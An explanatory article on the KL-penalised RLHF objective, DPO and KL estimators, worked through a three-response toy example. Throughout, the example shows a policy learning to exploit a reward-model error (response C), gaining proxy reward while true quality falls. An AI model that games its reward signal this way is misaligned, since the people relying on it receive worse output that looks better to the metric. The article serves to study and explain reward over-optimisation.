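# The KL-regularised objective in RLHF: how it works, where it fails, and how other penalties compare

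## The objective and why it carries a penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text. They fit a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher under the second model. They usually also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

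A language model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In RLHF, the policy, written π, is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The penalty measures how far π is from a fixed model called the *reference policy*, π_ref. This is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which developers make by further training a model pretrained on general text, using example responses that people wrote. The two policies are the same at the start of reinforcement learning.

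### From comparisons to a proxy reward

People are poor at giving text an absolute score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked labellers to rate text from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as the model changed, so they asked which of four texts was best instead. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) simplified this to pairs. Labellers saw two summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one, and the published dataset contains 64,832 such comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking was split into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36.

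The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns these choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score difference is the log odds of the preference. When two responses have equal scores, labellers are equally likely to pick either. With a lead of 1, they pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a lead of 3, 95%. To fit the scores, developers take a copy of the supervised model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. The result is the reward model, and its output is the *proxy reward*. Adding the same constant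 to every score doesn't change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had an average score of 0.

The *true reward* is the quality the designers care about, and the proxy is only an estimate of it from noisy data. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The team's reward models, when trained on four groups of labellers, predicted a fifth group's choices with about 70% accuracy.

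### A three-response example

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses. A is ordinary, B is good, and C exploits an error in the reward model.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B (good) | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| C (exploits the reward model) | 0.001 | 3 | −1 |

The proxy is right about A and B but badly wrong about C. Its scores imply that labellers would choose C over B 88% of the time, whereas labellers who followed the true reward would choose B 88% of the time. This kind of error can easily survive training because C is rare. If developers draw 1,000 pairs of responses from the reference policy, they can expect to see C about twice, so the proxy's score for C is mostly extrapolated from other responses.

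The reference policy earns an average true reward of 0.90 × 0 + 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × (−1) = 0.098, and an average proxy reward of 0.102. A policy that gives the three responses with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C earns an average proxy reward of p_B + 3p_C. Shifting any probability from A or B to C raises that sum, so if training maximises only the proxy reward, the optimum is to answer C every time. The proxy reward then rises to 3 and the true reward falls to −1. The reference probabilities don't enter this calculation, so C would still be the optimum if the reference policy produced it once in a billion responses.

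### The penalised objective

The standard RLHF objective brings the reference probabilities back in. For each prompt, training maximises

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence between policy and reference policy, averaged over the prompts in the training set. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away, and a smaller β lets the policy move further.

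KL divergence compares the two policies through the probability ratio u = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), and it comes in two directions:

- Reverse KL is the average of log u over responses drawn from the policy.
- Forward KL is the average of −log u over responses drawn from the reference policy.

Both divergences are zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise, and they are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Reverse KL is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference policy almost never gives, while forward KL is large when the policy almost never gives responses that the reference policy does give. For example, a policy that answers A half the time, B half the time and C never has a reverse KL of 0.52 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because the reference policy sometimes answers C.

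RLHF uses reverse KL, which suits training because the policy already generates the responses. Developers can compute log u for each response and subtract β log u from its score. Usage of the two names varies a little. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert applies "forward KL" to supervised fine-tuning, where the average is over the training data. In both uses, forward KL averages over the fixed distribution and reverse KL averages over the model being trained.

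In the example, a policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of log(1/0.001), or 6.91 nats. With β = 0.5 that costs 3.45, more than the 3 it earns, and the net value is −0.45 against 0.102 for staying at the reference policy. With β = 0.1 the cost is only 0.69, and always answering C is still far better than not moving at all. The penalty puts a price on the exploit, and whether the price is high enough depends on β. (The policy that actually maximises the objective gives all three responses, in proportions that β determines.)

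### Where the objective came from

The idea is older than RLHF. KL control is a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while keeping its deviation from a prior policy small. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on melodies from a corpus of 30,000 songs, then improved it by reinforcement learning on hand-written rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating notes too often. They used no human preferences in the training. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the reverse KL to the original network. Multiplying by c gives the RLHF objective with c in place of β. The rules were incomplete, and the original network was meant to supply what they left out.

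Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward model fitted to human choices and applied both to GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters. Their reference policy was usually the pretrained model, but for story continuations they first trained it further on books. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the resulting continuations to those of the original model 86% of the time. They held β fixed in some runs and adjusted it during training in others to reach a chosen KL.

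Stiennon and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, which became the usual choice. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions, producing the InstructGPT models. Labellers preferred the output of the largest one to that of GPT-3, the pretrained model on which it was built, 85% of the time. Even with the KL penalty, performance on public language benchmarks fell during reinforcement learning, so Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the policy for assigning high probability to pretraining text.

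### What the penalty is for

These papers give several reasons for the penalty, and it helps to split reverse KL into two parts before weighing them:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log π(y|x)] − E_{y∼π}[log π_ref(y|x)]

The first part is the negative of the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, so subtracting it adds a bonus for spread. Subtracting the second part adds a bonus for responses that are likely under the reference policy.

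One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy producing responses that the reward model can score accurately. Stiennon and colleagues say that it stops the policy from producing summaries too different from those the reward model saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues include it to limit over-optimisation, in which true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising, as in Response C. But the KL divergence measures distance from the reference policy, not the reward model's errors. Distance is a good substitute only to the extent that the reward model learned from responses like the reference policy's and becomes less reliable away from them. Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons on the changing policy's output and retrained the reward model on them.

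The penalty is also meant to keep the text fluent, and Ziegler and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a model without the penalty to write positive text, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. For every prompt they show, the model produced the same string of disconnected words, which the classifier rated 99.97% positive on average. When they added only an entropy bonus, the strings varied somewhat but were still gibberish. So the fluency must come from the part of the penalty that contains the reference probabilities. Similarly, in the three-response example with β = 0.5 and only the entropy bonus, the best policy answers C 98% of the time.

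Jaques and colleagues saw something similar in music. When they trained the network on the rules alone, the average log-probability of its choices under the original network fell to about the level of random choice among the 38 available actions. Ziegler and colleagues made fluency part of the task definition. Their labellers judged only the style of a continuation, so the KL term had to keep the text coherent and relevant to the prompt.

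An accident in the same project showed that the KL penalty can keep text readable but does not correct a reward that points the wrong way. A bug flipped the sign of the reward while the KL term kept pulling the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent prose. The authors were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

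The penalty's remaining purpose is to prevent collapse onto a single response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this danger exists even when the reward has no errors. A policy that maximises expected reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. If the proxy reward of C in the example is corrected to −1, the unpenalised optimum is to give B every time. This achieves the highest possible average reward, but the model can no longer give any other response. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for wanting only the single best answer in a task such as translation, but they argue that a full distribution also carries the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most probable output is often of poor quality.

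It is the entropy part of the penalty that prevents the collapse. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version that added only the log-probability under the original network to the reward, and its optimal policy is deterministic. In the example with β = 0.5, that version answers A every time. (In their listening test the melodies from this version were rated about as highly as those from the full KL objective, but they had generated them by sampling from the network's scores, which restores some randomness by hand.)

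How much these reasons matter depends on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking the response with a program or against a known answer, rather than from a learned reward model. Lambert notes that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation, and that many recent recipes have dropped the penalty to the reference policy, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He and his colleagues tested a small KL penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

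## The policy that maximises the objective

When β is above zero, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective for a given prompt, and it has a short formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), which increases with the proxy reward. The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt.

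### Deriving the formula

Take one prompt and suppose that the policy gives slightly more probability to response y. Per unit of added probability, the expected reward rises by r(y) and the KL divergence changes by log u(y) + 1, where u is the probability ratio. The objective therefore changes by

r(y) − β log u(y) − β

The added probability must come from other responses. If r − β log u is higher for one response than for another, moving probability from the second to the first raises the objective. At the maximum no such move helps, so r − β log u must have the same value, c, for every response. Then log u(y) = (r(y) − c)/β, and so π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−c/β). The probabilities sum to 1, so exp(c/β) = Z. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint.

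To confirm that π* really is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

When this expression replaces r in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so the objective reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at π*.

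In the three-response example with β = 0.5, Z is 0.900 + 0.732 + 0.403 = 2.035, and the objective's maximum value is 0.355. A policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of 1.62 nats from π*, so its value is 0.355 − 0.5 × 1.62 = −0.45, which matches the direct calculation.

### The example at different values of β

| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
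|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (reference policy) | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 2.92 | −0.93 | 6.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 6.91 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward peaks at about 0.25, near β = 0.67, and then falls. It turns negative once β drops below about 0.44, where C becomes more likely than B. These are exact optima, so a better training algorithm would not change them. With this proxy reward and β = 0.25, the optimal policy exploits the reward model 96% of the time.

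The collapse between β = 0.5 and β = 0.25 is abrupt because of how the formula treats the odds of two responses. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. C scores 3 more than A, which multiplies the odds of C against A by 20 at β = 1, by 403 at β = 0.5 and by about 163,000 at β = 0.25. Each halving of β squares the multiplier. Under the reference policy, A is 900 times as likely as C. Under the optimal policy, A is still about 45 times as likely at β = 1 and about twice as likely at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.25 C is about 180 times as likely as A.

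The penalty gives some protection against responses that are rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy produced C once in a billion responses instead of once in a thousand, C would have a probability of only about 0.003% at β = 0.25, and the policy would answer B 86% of the time. C would overtake B only below β = 0.11. But this protection grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. A response that is a thousand times rarer needs an extra reward of β log 1000 to compensate, which is 1.7 at β = 0.25.

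A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward, because a policy that gave it would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Training on this objective can therefore only reweight responses that the reference policy already produces. Zhao points out that a neural language model usually gives every token some probability, although the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. In practice, a good response that the reference policy almost never gives needs a very large reward advantage to become common.

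Conversely, the optimal policy gives every response some probability if the reference policy does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on reward models that score the steps of a solution, proves this and concludes that the optimal policy cannot collapse onto a few responses. That conclusion is true only in a formal sense, because the effect on diversity depends on how small the probabilities get. At β = 0.25, the probability of response A is still non-zero, but it has fallen from 90% to 0.5%.

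### Distribution matching and the Bayesian reading

Since J(π) equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to π*. For this reason, GX-Chen and colleagues describe regularised reinforcement learning as distribution matching. The penalty in the original objective is also a reverse KL, but it measures distance from the reference policy, where training starts, rather than from the target π*. The reward model, the reference policy and β determine π* before training begins.

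Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and then normalises. In their reading, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, π* is the posterior, and the evidence is the assumption that the response is optimal. For exp(r/β) to be a probability, rewards can't be positive. If the rewards have a maximum, subtracting it from every reward meets this condition and leaves π* unchanged.

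In the example, subtracting 3 gives A, B and C rewards of −3, −2 and 0. At β = 1 their likelihoods are 0.05, 0.14 and 1. The prior favours A over C by 900 to 1, the evidence favours C over A by 20 to 1, and the posterior favours A by 45 to 1. Halving β squares every likelihood, which counts the same evidence twice. At β = 0.25 the reward model's score counts as four independent observations, so if the reward model is wrong, the posterior becomes confident in the wrong response.

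In Bayesian terms, log Z is the log-probability of the evidence, and J(π)/β is a lower bound on it, called the evidence lower bound. The gap between the two is KL(π ‖ π*). Variational inference approximates a posterior that is too hard to compute by raising this bound, and Korbak and colleagues show that KL-regularised reinforcement learning is a case of it.

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that the main benefit of this view is that it separates two decisions: which distribution the model should have, and how to approximate it. Either can fail on its own. At β = 0.25 the target itself is bad, so better training won't help. Developers can also choose other targets. For example, if a dialogue system must never swear, they can take the reference policy, remove every response with a swear word and rescale the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1.

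Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view has limits. It gives little guidance on choosing β or other settings, and it doesn't explain why expected reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training in another team's earlier experiments. Treating exp(r/β) as a likelihood is also a choice. It reproduces the RLHF objective, but nothing in the preference data requires the reward model's score to count as evidence of exactly that strength.

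### Penalty or budget

Developers can cap KL divergence instead of penalising it, by maximising the expected proxy reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δ, where Δ is the KL budget. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this form in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to compare several training methods on equal terms, and state that it is equivalent to the penalised form.

Let π* be the optimum for some β, and let K be its KL divergence from the reference policy. Then π* has the highest expected reward of any policy within a KL budget of K, because a policy with a higher expected reward and no larger penalty would score higher on the objective. As β falls from a very large value towards zero, K rises continuously from zero to a ceiling, so every budget below the ceiling corresponds to some β. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) starts from the budget problem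 and proves that it has a unique solution, which is the reference policy multiplied by exp(αr) and normalised, with α chosen so that the KL divergence equals the budget Δ. This α is 1/β.

In the example, limiting the KL to 1.20 nats gives the β = 0.5 policy. Always answering C has a KL of 6.91 nats, and raising the limit beyond that has no further effect. Along the curve of optimal policies, β is also the rate at which proxy reward increases with KL. Another 0.01 nats of KL adds about 0.01 of proxy reward at the β = 1 optimum, but only 0.0025 at the β = 0.25 optimum.

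The two forms trace the same set of policies, but they respond differently to changes in the reward. If the reward model's scores all double and β stays at 0.5, the optimal policy becomes the one that β = 0.25 gave before, and the true reward drops from 0.16 to −0.93. With a KL budget of 1.20 nats, the optimal policy would be the same before and after the doubling. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale of their reward model by normalising its scores to variance 1 over the reference policy's responses.

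The forms also differ when there are many prompts. A single β allows a large KL on prompts where one response scores far above the rest and almost none where all responses score about the same. A single β therefore corresponds to a limit on the average KL over prompts. Capping the KL at 1.20 nats on every prompt would require a different β for each one.

### Direct preference optimisation

To use the formula directly, developers would need Z, which is a sum over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues' model generated 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there were more than 10^112 possible responses. Estimating Z from samples is also difficult, because rare responses with high rewards can make up most of it. In the example at β = 0.25, C contributes 96% of Z, but 100 samples from the reference policy will miss C about nine times in ten. When they do, the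 estimate will be about 6 instead of 169.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid Z altogether. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the formula solved for the reward, in which r is β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log u*(y₁) − β log u*(y₂)), where u* = π*/π_ref

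The probability of a preference now depends only on the optimal policy and the reference policy. DPO puts the trainable policy in place of π* and minimises the average of

−log σ(β log u(preferred) − β log u(rejected))

over the pairs that people judged. This is the loss used to fit a reward model, with β log u where the score used to be. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

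In the example, the optimal policy encodes the rewards. At β = 0.5, its values of β log u are −0.355 for A, 0.645 for B and 2.645 for C. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 3, each minus the constant β log Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a policy that represents it in this way, up to a constant for each prompt.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is scaled by a weight, which is larger when the policy ranks the pair worse. At the start, when the policy equals the reference policy, every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once β log u is 3 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, the pair's weight is below 0.05. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

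DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the comparisons are plentiful and cover all the responses, and the policy is flexible enough to represent π*. With limited data their optima can differ, because DPO never computes a KL divergence. If all the recorded comparisons are between responses A and B, the DPO loss depends only on the odds of B against A, so it is the same whether a third response, C, has a probability of 0.1% or 90%. In RLHF the reward model would have to extrapolate a score for C, but the penalty would still apply whenever the policy produced C. If labellers preferred B every time, the DPO loss would keep falling as the odds of B grew without limit, at any β. Zhao makes a similar point about comparisons that are nearly unanimous.

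### What a training run reaches

The formula describes whole responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. To sample from π* token by token, it would have to multiply the reference probability of each possible next token by the average of exp(r/β) over all the reference policy's possible completions. Computing that average is infeasible for a real model. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that the best policy within a KL budget is still an exponential tilt when each token depends on earlier ones, but this doesn't make the policy easy to compute. Training therefore has to approximate π* by adjusting a network's weights, and Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent π*.

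Training runs do not always reach the optimal policy. Each β has only one optimal policy and therefore only one optimal KL divergence, but Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values.

Rafailov and colleagues measured the shortfall on a task with a known reward. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and plotted reward against KL for 22 runs. DPO achieved higher reward at every level of KL than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. No policy can exceed the reward of the exact optimum at the same KL, so DPO's results show that PPO fell short of the optimum for the same objective. The test used one small model, GPT-2-large, and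 a simple reward, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger systems.

Sampling can get closer to π* than training does. One exact method draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the example, this accepts about one response in 17 at β = 1, but only one in 960 at β = 0.25.

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It approximates the optimal policy with less computation. With n = 3, it gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.729, 0.268 and 0.003. Its average proxy reward is 0.277, the same as for the β = 1 optimum, but its KL divergence is slightly higher (0.117 nats, compared with 0.104). Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that stays within a KL limit and achieves nearly the best possible reward under that limit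 must be close to the optimal policy in KL divergence. They also show that best-of-n approaches the optimum as responses get longer, assuming that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens.

However, policies that are close in KL can have different true rewards. Best-of-3 is only 0.013 nats from the β = 1 optimum, but its true reward is 0.27, compared with 0.21 for the optimum, because it produces C less often.

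When the proxy reward is wrong, a policy that falls short of the optimum can have a higher true reward. Suppose a run at β = 0.25 never samples C, and C's probability falls to almost nothing as the policy learns to prefer B. The policy would settle at about 14% A and 86% B. Its objective value would be 0.46, far below the maximum of 1.28, but its true reward would be 0.86, compared with −0.93 for the optimal policy. With more training or better exploration, the policy would find C, and its true reward would fall sharply with no change to β or the reward model.

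## How the penalty is estimated and applied in training

Developers can't compute the KL divergence exactly, because that would require summing over every possible response, so they estimate it from the responses the policy generates during training. Several formulas estimate its value reasonably well, but when used in training, some of them push the policy towards a different objective or don't pull it towards the reference policy at all.

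### From tokens to whole responses

Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of its probability ratio is a sum:

log u(y) = Σ_t log u_t, where u_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the prefix, meaning all the tokens before it. Averaging over the policy's responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

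KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t))]

Each term compares the two models' next-token distributions after the same prefix, and the prefixes come from the policy.

For example, suppose Responses B and C begin with the same token and Response A begins with a different one. At the β = 0.5 optimum, the KL divergence at the first token is 0.644 nats. If the first token is the one B and C share, the divergence at the second token is 0.993 nats. The policy produces that shared token 55.8% of the time, so the second token adds 0.558 × 0.993 = 0.554 nats on average. The total is 1.198 nats, which rounds to the 1.20 for whole responses.

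The estimate takes little compute. The policy has already generated the responses, so the reference model only has to compute the probabilities of their tokens, which takes one pass and no generation. Forward KL would need extra responses from the reference policy. Developers could compute each next-token KL exactly by summing over the vocabulary, but *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out that this takes a lot of memory at every position, so they usually use only the token that the policy sampled.

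### In the reward or in the loss

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise or lower the probability of each sampled token. The update is ∇log π, the direction in weight space that raises the token's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the reward.

In PPO-based RLHF, as in Ziegler et al., the penalty is part of the reward. The training code subtracts a penalty of β log u_t at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. It treats the penalty as a constant and doesn't differentiate it.

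Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, keeps the penalty separate from the reward. It draws a group of responses to each prompt and scales their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then adds a KL estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and the software differentiates the estimate along with the rest of the loss.

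The placement of the penalty affects the meaning of β. GRPO divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the reward's standard deviation, so in the original reward units the penalty's weight is β times that standard deviation. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effective weight is 0.5β when half the responses are correct and 0.3β when a tenth are. PPO-based code can avoid this by subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalising, as *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

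### Three estimators

The usual estimators come from a blog post by John Schulman, who also led the development of PPO. They use the inverse of the probability ratio, v = π_ref/π = 1/u:

- k1 = −log v
- k2 = ½ (log v)²
- k3 = v − 1 − log v

The table gives their values for the β = 0.5 optimum, with each response treated as a single token.

| Response | Policy probability | v | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
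| A | 0.442 | 2.035 | −0.71 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.359 | 0.275 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.198 | 0.005 | 5.29 | 13.99 | 4.29 |
| Average over the policy | | | 1.20 | 3.18 | 1.20 |

k1 is just log u, so its average is the reverse KL by definition. It is negative whenever the policy gives a response less often than the reference policy does. k3 adds v − 1, which averages to zero under the policy, so the average stays correct while every single value is zero or more. k2 is also never negative, but its average is close to the KL divergence only when the two policies are close, and here it is far too high.

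The advantage of k3 is its lower variance, with a standard deviation in the table of 1.54, against 2.22 for k1. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compared the estimators on random distributions over 100 outcomes and also found k3 the most accurate overall. But k3 can also have higher variance than k1. At the β = 0.25 optimum, the policy gives A only 0.5% of the time, so v for A is 169. A rare draw of A then produces a very large value of k3, which raises its standard deviation to 11.5, against 1.6 for k1. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of k3 can even be infinite, and that k3 is biased if the reference policy gives responses that the policy can't give.

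Some code makes k1 non-negative by replacing negative values with zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* describes this practice in AlpacaFarm, an open-source RLHF framework, and notes that it lowers the variance but biases the estimate. In the table, this replacement would raise the average from 1.20 to 1.51.

### What happens when the estimators are differentiated

A good estimate of the KL divergence doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its gradient. Take a fixed prefix and a next token drawn from the current policy. The derivation needs one identity: the average of ∇log π over the policy is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The true gradient of reverse KL is therefore

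∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[(log u + 1) ∇log π] = E_π[log u · ∇log π]

Differentiating each estimator on the sampled token gives:

- k1: the derivative is ∇log π, which averages to zero. The reference probability has disappeared, so the term adds noise and no penalty.
- k2: the derivative is log u · ∇log π, which averages to exactly the reverse-KL gradient.
- k3: the derivative is (1 − v) ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero and leaves −E_π[v ∇log π]. Since v converts an average over the policy into an average over the reference policy, this equals −E_{π_ref}[∇log π], the gradient of forward KL.

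So k2 has the right gradient in the loss even though it misestimates the KL divergence, while k1 and k3 estimate the divergence correctly but have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos explain that a change in the policy's weights changes both the value of log u for each token and how often the policy draws that token. Differentiating an estimate on tokens already drawn captures only the change in value, and putting the estimate in the reward captures only the change in frequency. For k1 the change in value averages to zero, so k1 in the reward gives the full gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that this equals the expected gradient of k2 in the loss.

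(Tang and Munos call the divergence that k3 minimises "reverse KL" because it reverses their target. In the terms used here it is forward KL.)

The forward-KL penalty from k3 is unintended and comes entirely from the v − 1 term that Schulman added to reduce variance. Tang and Munos multiply that term by a constant λ and show that the KL estimate stays unbiased for any λ, but the strength of the penalty in the loss is proportional to λ.

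The accident matters in the three-response example. The coefficient on C at the β = 0.5 optimum is 5.29 with k2 but only 0.995 with k3, and 1 − v can never exceed 1 however rare C is under the reference policy. With k3 in the loss and β = 0.5, training would settle at about 15% A, 2% B and 83% C, with a true reward of −0.80. The intended objective gives C 20% of the time and has a true reward of 0.16. (Some developers choose forward KL deliberately, usually in the hope of keeping more diversity.)

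k3 does more harm in the reward. There its expected gradient is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, so part of the term pushes the policy away from the reference. At the β = 0.25 optimum, k3 is 163 for A and 5.9 for C. Subtracting those numbers from the reward would make A rarer still, although the reference policy gives A 90% of the time.

One simple repair is to add the same estimator to both the reward and the loss. On samples from the current policy, this restores the correct gradient because each placement supplies the part the other lacks. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines estimators in a term called k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses k1, minus its group average, as a fixed coefficient on ∇log π. With N responses in the group, this shrinks the KL gradient by a factor of (N − 1)/N, but the reward gradient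 shrinks equally, so β still sets the same balance between them.

### Long responses and old samples

The derivation assumes that the prefix is fixed. In a full response, the choice of one token also affects the KL divergence at every later token, and a loss that adds up separate token penalties misses this effect. In the two-token version of the example, k2 in the loss gives the opening token of B and C a coefficient of 1.72. The full gradient adds the 0.99 nats expected at the next token. Tang and Munos recover the full gradient by multiplying each token's ∇log π by the sum of log u_t from that token to the end of the response. Reinforcement learning code does much the same with rewards, so a penalty in the reward usually already accounts for later tokens.

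The mismatch is greater when k3 is used in the loss. The prefixes come from the policy, but the gradient at each token is an average over the reference policy. Tang and Munos note that the result isn't part of the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole responses.

The derivation also assumes that the samples come from the current policy. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so after the first update the responses came from a slightly older policy. The standard correction multiplies each term by an importance weight, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO applies this weight to the reward and clips the weight to limit the size of the update. A penalty in the reward is weighted and clipped too, but code that puts the penalty in the loss commonly omits the weight,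 which biases the gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this bias in GRPO. Liu and colleagues propose turning the loss term into a coefficient on ∇log π, then weighting and clipping it like a reward.

Weights for whole responses are accurate in theory but very noisy. If every token in a 1,000-token response is only 1% more likely under the current policy than under the old one, the response's weight is about 21,000. Developers therefore usually weight tokens separately and accept some bias.

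### What the choice does to trained models

The most extensive comparison is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, using a checker that compared each final answer to the known one. They drew five responses per problem from the current policy and tried k1 and k3 in both positions, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

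| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient on a fixed prefix | Training in the runs by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k2 in loss | Reverse KL | Not tested |
| k3 in reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | Forward KL | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1. At β = 0.05 it performed much as it did without a penalty, as expected from a penalty whose gradient averages zero.

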